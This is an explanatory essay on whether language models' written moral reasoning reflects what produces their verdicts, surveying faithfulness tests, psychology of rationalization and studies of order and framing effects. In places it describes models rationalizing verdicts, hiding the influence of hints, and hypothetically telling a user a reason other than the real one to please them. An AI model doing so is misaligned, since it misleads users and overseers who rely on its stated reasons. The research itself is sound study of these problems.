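# Whether language models' stated moral reasoning reflects what drives their verdicts

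## Moral verdicts, written reasoning and what makes reasoning faithful

People now ask large language models moral questions as well as factual ones. A model's reply to a moral question usually contains a verdict, which is its final moral answer, such as a choice, a judgement of right or wrong, or a recommendation. The reply usually also contains stated reasoning, which is any text that gives reasons for the verdict, and which sometimes weighs ethical theories by name. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it correctly shows what produced the verdict. Readers can rarely tell from the text alone whether the reasoning is faithful, because a model can write good reasons for a verdict it reached in some other way.

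*MOREBENCH* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios for testing models, includes a dilemma about an AI that distributes COVID tests during a global health crisis. The AI can give the tests away, which would help low-income communities at once and might save lives, or it can sell them at a minimal price and spend the revenue on better tests, which could help millions more people later. One model given this dilemma was Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, which means it was trained to write at length before it answers. In its text, the model uses utilitarianism to argue for helping the future millions and deontology to argue for a duty to help people who are suffering now. It then picks justice as the strongest consideration and proposes free tests for the poorest, a small charge for everyone else, and subsidies from charities.

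Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories in which the rightness of an act depends only on outcomes. Deontology is the family in which some duties, rights or rules bind whatever the outcome. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, describe the standard objection to each. Consequentialism can justify troubling acts when the results are good, and strict rule-following can forbid a harmless lie that would prevent serious harm. The two families are less neatly divided in the COVID case than the model's text suggests, since a consequentialist could well favour free tests because early testing slows the outbreak.

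A compromise is awkward to analyse, so this example uses a simpler, invented answer to the same dilemma. The model writes that consequentialism favours selling the tests, because better tests will help more people. It writes that deontology favours giving them away, because there is a duty to help people in need now and even a small charge shuts out the poorest. It concludes that the duty weighs more and recommends free distribution. The text presents this duty as the reason for the verdict, but the duty may not be what produced it.

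### How the text and the verdict come about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one of them, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write this down for the case in which the reasoning comes first. With x for the prompt, c for the reasoning, ŷ for the answer and M for the model:

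c ~ M(· | x), then ŷ ~ M(· | x, c)

The model draws the reasoning given the prompt, and then draws the answer given the prompt and the reasoning together.

Stated reasoning that comes before the verdict is a reasoning trace. It can influence the verdict because c is one of the inputs in the second half of the formula. When the model computes the probabilities of "free" and "sell", the sentence about the duty to the poorest is already in the text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to expect such influence on hard problems. The computation behind any single token has a fixed depth, so a model cannot run a search whose length depends on the problem within one such step. It can get round this limit by writing down a partial result and conditioning its next computation on it. In an idealised setting, a transformer (the standard type of language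 model) that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can carry out any computation of t(n) steps. However, a choice between free and paid tests may need no long search. A model might well be able to make it straight from the prompt, and the trace would then have less influence on the verdict.

The model still has access to the prompt when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. When the model takes the shortcut, the reasoning can be fluent and relevant but contribute nothing to the answer.

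A post-hoc explanation is stated reasoning that the model writes after it has given the verdict. The draws then happen in reverse order, first ŷ ~ M(· | x), then an explanation e ~ M(· | x, ŷ). The explanation cannot change ŷ, although it may affect the model's later answers in the same conversation. Samway and colleagues used the two orders as experimental conditions, with the model reasoning before it decides in one and after it decides in the other. A post-hoc explanation can still be true, just as a person can sometimes correctly explain a decision they made yesterday. But its truth depends on whether the model can recover what led to the verdict, and a model that cannot will still produce reasons that fit the verdict.

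With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the "thinking" text shown to readers is the trace itself. Companies with closed models, including OpenAI, tend to show a generated summary instead, as *MOREBENCH* notes, so many readers never see the trace. The model computed its verdict from the trace, not the summary, so the summary is much like a post-hoc explanation and may have errors of its own. Closed models are also harder to experiment on. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, wanted to insert reasoning from elsewhere into models' traces but found this difficult with closed models. When they supplied the reasoning as an earlier turn of the conversation, the models often treated it as the user's writing.

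### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people. Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a woman who gives money to a hospital may want patients to recover and believe that her gift will help them. She may also want a seat on the board and believe that the gift will get her one. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the gift. On Davidson's account, the reason for which she gave is the one that caused her to give.

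The COVID answer has this structure. The duty to the poorest is a reason for free distribution, and the model wrote it down. Whether the model recommended free distribution because of it is a question about causes, and a closer reading of the argument will not answer it. One can ask the question without assuming that a model has desires or beliefs. It takes only considerations that support a verdict and causes that bring it about. Where the two part company, the result is rationalization: reasons that the model composes to support a verdict it reached on other grounds. (Davidson used the word more broadly, for any explanation of an act by the agent's reasons.)

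Davidson later saw that a desire and belief can cause what someone does without being the reason they do it. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hand opens. His desire and belief cause this, but he does not let go for that reason. Similarly, a model's reasoning trace might push its verdict towards "free" merely because the word "free" occurs in it a dozen times. The verdict would then depend on the text but not on the argument in it.

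The invented answer also contains the phrase that the duty "weighs more", which a reader may take for a report of belief in a moral theory. A credence in a moral theory is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the theory is true, though philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a credence at all. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology thinks consequentialism somewhat more likely to be true, but those numbers alone don't determine a verdict. The person might follow the likelier theory, or might side with deontology because selling the tests is a grave wrong on that theory, while the options differ only slightly on consequentialism. A credence also differs from a stated weight, which is how much a consideration or theory counts according to the model's own text, and from a decision weight, which is how much a consideration in fact shifts the model's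 verdicts. Researchers estimate decision weights from the model's choices. "The duty weighs more" is a stated weight. It doesn't establish the duty's decision weight, which could be large or nil, or the model's credence in deontology, if it has one.

### Four properties under one name

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it gives a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the output. A causal abstraction is a simplified model that keeps the important causes and gets the relations between them right, so the explanation need not list every operation in the network. The COVID answer would be faithful if the exclusion of the poorest led the model to its verdict in the way the text describes, and nothing else important did.

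Checking directly whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what drives its verdict would require reading the model's internal values, and Han and colleagues observe that nobody can do this in full. Researchers instead test for a property that is easier to check and that a faithful text should have. At least four different properties are called faithfulness, and a text can have one without the others.

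One is mention, which means that the text includes the factors that changed the verdict. The usual test adds a cue to the prompt that sways the model, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the user adds a wish that nobody should have to pay, and the verdict changes from selling to free distribution, but the reasoning mentions only duty. The user's wish is an unmentioned influence, a factor that changes the verdict but that the stated reasoning does not present as a reason. Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every such omission as unfaithfulness. They argue that a few sentences cannot include everything that happened in a large distributed computation, and that a text that leaves something out may be right about the rest. They call this incompleteness. Their objection is good when the omitted factor played a minor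 part, but weaker when that factor alone reversed the verdict, because a reader of the reasoning would want to know that.

A verdict causally depends on a reasoning trace if it would have been different, or less likely, had the trace said something else. Verdicts cannot depend on post-hoc explanations in this way, and reading a trace cannot show whether the verdict depends on it. Jia and colleagues stress that testing this requires altering the trace and observing the verdict. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), for example, inserts a hint into the thinking section of three open-weight models and measures how often an expected element appears in the answers, with 100 samples for each of 50 queries in each condition.

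Researchers take many samples because a verdict is a draw from a probability distribution, as is the trace before it. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is too little to support causal claims. Suppose, with invented numbers for the COVID case, that a researcher keeps the trace unchanged, samples 100 verdicts, and gets 80 for free distribution. The researcher then replaces the sentence about the poorest with one stating that the charge would deter nobody, and only 50 of 100 verdicts favour free distribution. Replacing that sentence has lowered support by 30 percentage points, which measures how much the verdict depends on it. Other sentences in the same trace may make no difference. Barez and colleagues therefore ask whether the answer survives negating a single step, as well as whether the conclusion depends on the reasoning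 as a whole.

Many studies measure agreement, meaning whether the written reasoning and the verdict support the same option. This is easy to check, because a human or a second model can read the two separately and note which option each supports. But agreement is weak evidence that the reasoning produced the verdict, since a model that rationalizes composes its reasons to fit. Disagreement is more informative, because if the reasoning argues for selling and the verdict is free distribution, something other than that argument produced the verdict.

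The last property is predictability, which means that a reader can predict the verdict, or the verdicts in changed cases, from the text. For the original case, Jia and colleagues measure it as the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains for a reader who has only the reasoning C. A separate model acts as the reader. If it gives "free" a probability of 0.95, about 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain; if it gives both options equal probability, one bit remains. Predicting verdicts in changed cases is a stricter test. In a version that *Position* (2026) sets out, the experimenter alters the factors in the prompt that the reasoning presented as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implied. For example, the COVID answer rests on the exclusion of the poorest. If the prompt said that every poor household had a voucher covering the charge,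 a reader would expect the model to recommend selling the tests. If the model still recommended free tests, the reader's prediction from the text would be wrong. This property matters most to people who intend to rely on a model's moral advice in the next case.

Readers can use a model's written reasoning to predict its verdicts even if the reasoning did not cause them. Suppose that training gave a model a settled aversion to shutting out the poor. The aversion could produce the verdict directly and, separately, produce a paragraph that correctly describes the aversion. Rewriting the paragraph would then leave the verdict unchanged. Jia and colleagues would not call this reasoning faithful, even though it correctly shows what produced the verdict, because they require the model to use what it writes. Barez and colleagues likewise want the conclusion to depend on the reasoning. But if "faithful"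 required causal dependence, every post-hoc explanation would be unfaithful, even a true one. It makes more sense to treat dependence as strong evidence about whether a reasoning trace is faithful, and as one of the useful properties a trace can have.

Tests of these properties also disagree in practice. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed the mention test, on multi-step factual questions with no moral content, and ran two other tests on them. In one they replaced the whole trace with three dots, and in the other they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn single reasoning steps. Both tests checked whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the traces passed one of these other tests. The two tests also disagreed with each other. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, did comparatively well on the dots test and badly on the unlearning test, while a Llama model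 of similar size did the reverse. A reported rate of "unfaithful reasoning" therefore means little unless one knows which property the researchers tested.

### Stance consistency and causal influence

Han and colleagues offer a formal definition that joins two of these properties, agreement and causal dependence. They divide a model's output o into reasoning r, an optional explanation e and an answer a. A function S gives the stance of each part, meaning the option that it supports. The output has stance consistency, written χ(o) = 1, if every part keeps the stance of the text before it or else openly identifies what was wrong there. To test causal influence, the researchers insert a piece of contrary reasoning r′ at the start of the trace and let the model carry on, which yields a second output o′. The influence is present, κ(o, o′) = 1, if the stance of the model's reasoning or of its answer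 differs from what it was in o. The model's reasoning is faithful on that item if and only if

χ(o) = 1 and χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1

They apply the definition only where r′ opposes the stance the model took on its own, because if r′ supported that stance, a lack of change would show nothing.

In the COVID dilemma, r′ might be the argument that a minimal charge deters nobody and that the revenue will save millions. If the model continues in that vein and recommends selling, it counts as faithful, however poor the inserted argument is. If it accepts the argument in its trace and then recommends free tests without comment, consistency fails and it counts as unfaithful. Both results seem right, but the result is more troubling in a third case, where the model may explain why the claim about the charge is false and return to free tests. Consistency holds because the model openly justified its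 departure, but neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed stance from the original output, so κ is 0 and the formula gives "unfaithful". A model that corrects the inserted reasoning can still reach a new answer in a task with four or five options, but not in a moral choice between two, so a researcher who applied the measure to dilemmas would have to count open rebuttals separately.

The benchmark has 7,186 items but no moral task; the closest is a set of legal questions. Its results still show that models achieve agreement more often than they meet the full definition. The ordinary outputs of Qwen3-32B were stance-consistent in 99% of cases, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family in 93%. Under the full definition, the scores fell to 73% and 56%. Neither condition requires a trace to mention every influence on the verdict, so a trace can meet both and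 still leave out an influence.

### Plausibility, good argument and honesty

A text is plausible when its readers find it convincing. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's written reasoning engages the same internal concepts as its direct answer, then removed the shared concepts to see how far the probability of the answer fell. The overlap of concepts was a poor guide to this causal effect, which varied considerably with layer depth. If even a match between internal representations can mislead, plausibility is weaker evidence still that written reasoning reflects what drives the model's answer.

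The quality of an argument is also separate from its faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct and consistent with one another, and they note that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. *MOREBENCH* grades the quality of moral reasoning using 23,018 criteria from 53 experts in moral philosophy. One criterion for the COVID dilemma requires actionable next steps. Qwen3-30B's trace met it, but a trace from Claude Opus 4.1, which contained little beyond a plan to give a balanced analysis, did not. These grades measure how well the models argue, but a trace could earn top marks without having affected the verdict. Conversely, a model that always picks whichever option requires no sacrifice, and gives that as its reason, argues badly but is faithful. Barez and colleagues list soundness, the conformity of the reasoning to proper standards,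 among their four requirements, but grant that it is not strictly necessary because the model may itself reason incorrectly. That seems right, and it means soundness should not be part of the definition of faithfulness.

Honesty concerns whether a speaker asserts what they believe, so an unfaithful text need not be a lie. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. The model may have intended to deceive them, but a simpler explanation is that it had no access to its own method and gave the usual account of how people add. A faithful trace can also lead to a dishonest reply. For example, a trace might accurately record that the model will recommend free tests because the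 user wants to hear it, but will tell the user that justice demands them.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the duty to the poorest is enough to make the model recommend free tests, and so is a habit, left over from training, of choosing whatever option the prompt describes as humanitarian. The scenario in *MOREBENCH* does describe free distribution that way. The model's reasoning mentions only the duty. If an experimenter adds the vouchers, so that the charge excludes nobody, the model still recommends free tests because of the humanitarian label. If the experimenter instead deletes the label and leaves the charge as it was, the model still recommends free tests because of the duty. The model recommends selling only when both are gone. An experimenter who changes one factor at a time will therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters. Rewriting the trace to leave out the duty doesn't change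 the verdict either, because the label is still in the prompt.

The text in this case agrees with the verdict but omits one cause and misleads a reader about the voucher case. Because it is right about the cause it names, incompleteness in Zaman and Srivastava's sense describes it better than rationalization does. In a variant of the case, the label settles the verdict by itself, and the duty would matter only if the label were absent. The model's verdicts in all four combinations of duty and label are the same as before, but the stated reason does not operate, so the text is a rationalization. Davidson's donor example raises the same question of whether a stated reason operated, and verdicts alone cannot answer it for a model. Answering it would require evidence about the internal computation, of the kind that Wang and colleagues seek when they remove concepts and measure the effect.

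In the next case, the model writes an essay that sets out the arguments for selling and for free distribution, finds them equally strong, and recommends free distribution. Suppose we sample the verdict 100 times after the same essay and get each option about half the time. Chance in the sampling then determined the recommendation. If the model wrote that the arguments were equally strong and that it simply had to pick, its text is faithful, even though the reasoning favours neither option. But if it added at the end that duty tipped the balance, it reported a cause that did not exist.

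The usual tests handle this case badly. A reader of the essay can predict the verdict no better than chance, so predictability is at its lowest. Han and colleagues allow "I don't know" as a stance, so a definite answer after an essay with that stance breaks stance consistency unless the model explains the step. But replacing the essay with a one-sided one would probably change the verdict, so the case can pass a test of causal dependence even though the original essay did not select an option. Repeated sampling also guards against the opposite mistake of treating a verdict as arbitrary when it is not. If 95 of the 100 verdicts after the balanced essay favour free tests, something that the essay does not present as decisive is settling the choice.

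In the last case the text does drive the verdict, but an unstated cue has slanted the text. The user mentions in passing that charging for tests is distasteful. The model never refers to the remark in its trace, but it writes at length about the poorest households and only briefly about the better tests, so by the end free distribution is the natural conclusion. Macar and colleagues found this pattern in a DeepSeek reasoning model, though on multiple-choice questions that tested knowledge rather than moral judgment. They selected 40 questions on which a hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the opening of that trace to a prompt without the hint, extending it one sentence at a time and sampling 100 continuations at each length. The model gave the hinted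 answer more often as they included more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. Across their traces the model also wrote "Wait", a typical sign of second thoughts, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

A slanted trace meets the criteria of causal dependence and agreement but fails the criterion of mention. Two definitions of complete reasoning also give different results for it. Barez and colleagues call reasoning complete when it discloses all the critical causes, so this trace is incomplete because it omits the user's remark. Jia and colleagues call reasoning complete when the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once one has the reasoning (I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where P is the prompt, A the answer and C the reasoning). If the remark affected the answer only through the trace, the trace is complete by this definition even though it omits the remark. The trace fairly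 records the argument that led the model to its recommendation, so a reader can use it to check that argument. But it doesn't show that a user who found free handouts distasteful might have received a different argument and the opposite recommendation.

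## Reasons written before the verdict and reasons written after it

A model rationalizes when it writes reasons for a verdict it reached on other grounds, and it can do this before stating the verdict as well as after. For example, a model might be set to recommend free COVID tests regardless of what it writes first, and fill its reasoning trace with arguments for them. The order therefore doesn't show whether a text is a rationalization, but it may affect both the verdict and the reasons. Researchers can easily ask a model for each order and compare the results. Psychologists studied the same question in people long before language models existed, and they developed some of the methods needed to answer it.

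### People who judge first and look for reasons afterwards

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the night, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Most people who hear the story immediately say that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, although the story rules this out. Many finally say that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

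Haidt's explanation is the social intuitionist model, in which a quick, automatic intuition produces the moral judgment, and reasoning follows when somebody asks for a justification. The person then builds a case like a lawyer, taking reasons from their culture's shared ideas about what makes acts wrong. For example, a child may say that an act is wrong because the culprit will get punished. But young children also say that hitting is wrong when nobody punishes it, so their judgment can't rest on the threat of punishment. Haidt allows that private reasoning can change a judgment, though in his model this is rare. It happens either by sheer logic when the intuition is weak or by prompting a new intuition, as when someone imagines being in another person's place.

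Much of the evidence came from outside morality, and Haidt presented the model as plausible rather than established. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter (1966), some participants took a placebo before a series of electric shocks, believing that the pill caused symptoms like those of a shock. They tolerated four times as much shock as people who could not attribute their racing hearts to a pill. Only 25% of the first group said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The rest offered other explanations, and one suggested that building radios as a teenager had made him used to shocks. The experimenters could tell that these explanations left out the cause because they had introduced it themselves.

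The Julie and Mark story gives researchers less control. In the unpublished interviews behind it, the share of people who called the siblings' behaviour OK rose only from 20% to 32% after an interviewer countered their reasons for condemning it. Haidt and Fredrik Björklund later reported that a distracting attention task made people more dumbfounded but did not change their judgments, as one would expect if the judgments did not depend on the reasoning. Critics, including Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubt that people who condemn the siblings are so short of reasons. Listeners may not believe that nobody was harmed, and may condemn the siblings because of the risk. In the 2015 study, only 3 of the 14 people who had no supporting reasons disapproved. Some people may also have taken "Was it OK?" as a question about what society accepts.

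If the critics are right, many of the supposed rationalizations were people's real reasons, which the interviewer had wrongly ruled out. Prompts for models have the same weakness. An experimenter can write that vouchers cover the charge for COVID tests, but the model may still treat the charge as a barrier.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, established which factors affected people's moral judgments before asking anyone for reasons. On a website, 332 people rated harmful choices from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, each differing in one factor. In one scenario, a man pulls a lever that drops somebody from a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, and the victim's body slows the boxcar, saving five people. In the scenarios paired with it, he pushes the victim by hand, fails to pull a lever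 that would prevent the fall, or diverts the boxcar to save the five and causes the victim's death as a side effect.

These comparisons test three principles: harm is worse when it is caused through physical contact than without it (the contact principle), by an act rather than an omission (the action principle), and as an intended means rather than a foreseen side effect (the intention principle). The ratings followed the principles in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

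The researchers then showed people pairs of scenarios that they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to justify the difference. An answer was sufficient if it named a factual difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings. People gave sufficient answers in 81% of cases for action, 60% for contact and only 32% for intention. For the intention pairs, people said they were unsure how to justify their ratings in 22% of answers and denied any moral difference between the scenarios in 17%. In another 29%, they said that they had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or brought in facts that were not in the story. People gave such answers after 9% of the intention pairs they had judged and 5% of the action pairs. Real slips should have been equally common for every principle, so Cushman and colleagues concluded that people had invented some of these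 answers.

The same people could therefore account for one influence on their judgments but not another, and a single overall rate of rationalization would hide this. The 81% figure doesn't show that people used the action principle when they judged, because they saw the two scenarios side by side when they gave their reasons and may have worked out the difference only then.

People will even justify positions that they did not take. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Some statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant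 turned the page and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. When participants turned back to discuss their answers, their original ratings appeared beside two reversed statements. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Many had expressed firm opinions. The reversals they accepted moved their position by 4.4 points on average, and they accepted 31.4% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged from transcripts what position each person was defending. Their scores correlated with the ratings on the page at 0.71 for the reversed statements that participants had accepted and at 0.59 for the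 unaltered ones, so people's arguments fitted the reversed views at least as well as their real ones.

This result does not fit Haidt's model neatly. Hall and colleagues point out that if a gut feeling had produced the original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. Some participants may have inferred what they thought from what they seemed to have written. A language model that explains its verdict is in a similar position. It generates a post-hoc explanation e ~ M(· | x, ŷ), where the verdict ŷ is input text, and the computation would be the same if someone else had written that text.

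### The same dilemmas in two orders

Samway and colleagues compared reasons written before the verdict with reasons written after it on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups. The groups had one to five people and varied in age, gender, social status and fitness. The design follows the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected over 40 million human choices. The researchers gathered 425,600 responses, usually five from each model for each dilemma and order.

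After reading about 100 responses, the researchers drew up a list of 16 rationales. Eight count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, the most years of life or the people who will contribute most to society. The other eight count as deontological, such as treating everyone as equals, choosing at random, protecting the vulnerable and obeying the law. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each piece of reasoning without seeing the decision and listed its rationales from most to least relevant. The first rationale had a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on.

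Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with those of two graduate students (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect), but some are doubtful. In one published example, a model chooses whether to save five men or five homeless people, and its trace leans towards the group of higher social standing. The model then saves the homeless people without comment, and Gemini labels the trace as an argument for the underprivileged.

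The researchers used two measures. CDGAP is the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). UTILITY applies only where the groups differ in size. It is the number of extra lives a model saved by choosing larger groups, divided by the number it could have saved, so it runs from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger group). The averages across models were as follows.

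| Measure and order | Overall | Age | Gender | Social status | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDGAP, reasoning first | 0.052 | 0.364 | −0.143 | −0.042 | 0.028 |
| CDGAP, decision first | 0.230 | 0.576 | −0.003 | 0.103 | 0.243 |
| UTILITY, reasoning first | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.769 | 0.795 |
| UTILITY, decision first | 0.641 | 0.610 | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.648 |

Leaving aside text that fits no label, the average CDGAP of 0.052 for reasoning before the decision means about 53% consequentialist and 47% deontological rationales, and the average of 0.230 for explanations afterwards means about 62% and 38%. Models therefore use more deontological rationales when they reason first than when they explain themselves afterwards. Samway and colleagues write in their summary that reasoning before the decision tends to favour deontology, but on these averages it is almost evenly split.

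Models that decided first gave more consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group less often. Both can be true because many consequentialist rationales don't depend on how many people are saved. A model that saves one doctor rather than five criminals can appeal to the doctor's future contribution to society. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model deciding at once relies on associations learned in training, then constructs a consequentialist justification for the result. That would be rationalization much as Haidt describes it in people. The averages are compatible with this hypothesis but don't test it, because they would look the same if the models had chosen the doctor for the sake of future patients and then correctly said so.

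The two prompts also differed in wording. When the researchers asked for a decision and then a "Scratchpad", most models wrote the scratchpad first. The researchers therefore renamed it "Reasoning" in the decision-first prompt, which may have affected the answers. Models may also have chosen options by position. A model that always chose the first option would have a UTILITY of about 0.5, since the larger group can appear in either position. If models do this more when they decide first, part of the fall to 0.641 comes from this habit rather than from giving less weight to group size.

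Reasoning before the verdict had moved the rationales towards deontology, whereas training models to reason at length moved them towards consequentialism, although both raised UTILITY. Samway and colleagues paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary models that reasoned before deciding. UTILITY was higher in all six reasoning models, and CDGAP was higher in five. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a UTILITY of 0.58 and a CDGAP of −0.08, while its reasoning counterpart had a UTILITY of 0.87 and a CDGAP of 0.26.

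The researchers also compared four models before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. UTILITY rose in all four models, while CDGAP fell in three and rose in the smallest.

Samway and colleagues found no strong correlation between CDGAP and UTILITY across the models, so the theories a model writes about and the choices it makes can vary separately. This is a reason to be cautious about using CDGAP to compute a model's credences in moral theories. Every model also used more consequentialist rationales when the groups were unequal than when they were equal, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

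### Why reasons written first match the choices better

Individual rationales tracked the models' choices better than CDGAP did. For each rationale, Samway and colleagues correlated its share of a model's text with the model's UTILITY. Models that wrote more about the number of lives at stake saved the larger group more often. Models that wrote more about treating everyone as equals also did, even though that rationale counts as deontological. The correlations were generally much stronger when the reasoning came before the verdict.

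One explanation is that the reasons influenced the choice, which is possible only when the model writes them first. Another is that a model can justify the same choice in many ways afterwards. A model that has saved a doctor rather than five criminals might mention the doctor's future work, the doctor's past work or the criminals' guilt. From the reason it gave, we could infer little about how often it saves the larger group in other cases.

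Samway and colleagues think the pattern makes reasoning before the decision look more faithful, but they say they cannot establish causality. Their correlations are across models rather than across individual decisions. For example, one hypothetical model might mention the number of lives in 90% of its traces and save the larger group 95% of the time, while another mentions it in 40% and saves the larger group 60% of the time. Many such models would produce a strong correlation even if none of their decisions depended on the traces. General ability could explain both figures, since more capable models had higher UTILITY whether they reasoned before or after deciding, and may also write more about numbers. A model might also favour the larger group from the start and write a trace that fits, which researchers can investigate by examining the model's internal activations.

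Haidt raised the same objection to a study of people. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and concluded that the belief shaped the judgment. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief. This is hard to settle in people, but researchers can alter a model's trace and sample the decision again.

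### Verdicts that change with the order and the telling

The order of writing also matters when models judge everyday conflicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information. The standard prompt asked for the verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, with rates from 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30% for Qwen 2.5.

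Some verdicts change by chance. When the researchers ran the standard prompt three times on all the posts, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of them. But the figure of 22.8% comes from 100 posts that the researchers had chosen so that four of the verdicts were equally common. In the full set, the models blamed the other party in 55.6% of verdicts, and these were by far the most stable. Rewording a post or adding to it changed only 8.9% of them, compared with 54.0% of the verdicts that no one was at fault. The 100 posts therefore included a larger share of borderline cases than the full set, and repeat runs on them would probably have produced inconsistent verdicts more than 8.3% of the time.

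A better comparison comes from the same 100 posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, and still asked for the verdict first. This changed 22.5% of verdicts. Asking for reasons first changed about as many, so deliberation probably does not explain the whole effect. However, the share of verdicts that put the fault on one side alone was slightly lower with the explanation first (67.2%) than with the verdict first (71.0%).

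The style of narration also affected the verdicts. Trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Rewriting the posts without the forum's slang, as a plain first-person account or in the third person, changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and found the central conflict intact in all of them. However, the models received different instructions and labels with the rewritten posts, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that a new narrator can subtly change how intentional an act seems, which can be morally relevant.

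In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong to do so. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three models blamed him. They explained that he had been paternalistic or judgmental, or had failed to respect her autonomy. His behaviour was the same in both versions, so although it may well have contributed to the new verdict, it can't explain why the verdict changed.

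Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such explanations are rationalizations that depend on the verdict. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the explanation changes with the verdict, which a true explanation would also do.

Reasoning models were also sensitive to these changes. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. Reasoning models write a trace before replying, so asking for the verdict first changes only the order within the reply. The models checked or reconsidered their view in 45.8% of the traces. When a model did this on a dilemma under all three prompt formats, it gave the same verdict across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it did so under none. The checking may not have caused the changes in verdict, because when one model checked its view on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time.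 This suggests that hard dilemmas lead to both checking and changed verdicts.

A verdict that moves with the order of writing is not by itself proof of unfaithfulness, because the two orders are different ways of reaching a verdict. Let x₁ be a prompt that asks for reasons first and x₂ one that asks for the verdict first. The probabilities of a verdict v are then

P₁(v) = Σ_c M(c | x₁) · M(v | x₁, c)

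P₂(v) = M(v | x₂)

P₁ is an average over all the traces c that the model might write, and it need not equal P₂. Suppose a model writes mainly about numbers in 60% of its traces and then saves the larger group 95% of the time. In the other 40%, it writes mainly about age and saves the larger group 55% of the time. Overall, it saves the larger group in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 79% of cases. If it had to decide immediately, the same model might save the larger group in only 64% of cases. Despite this difference, the traces and the post-hoc explanations could all correctly describe what led to their respective verdicts.

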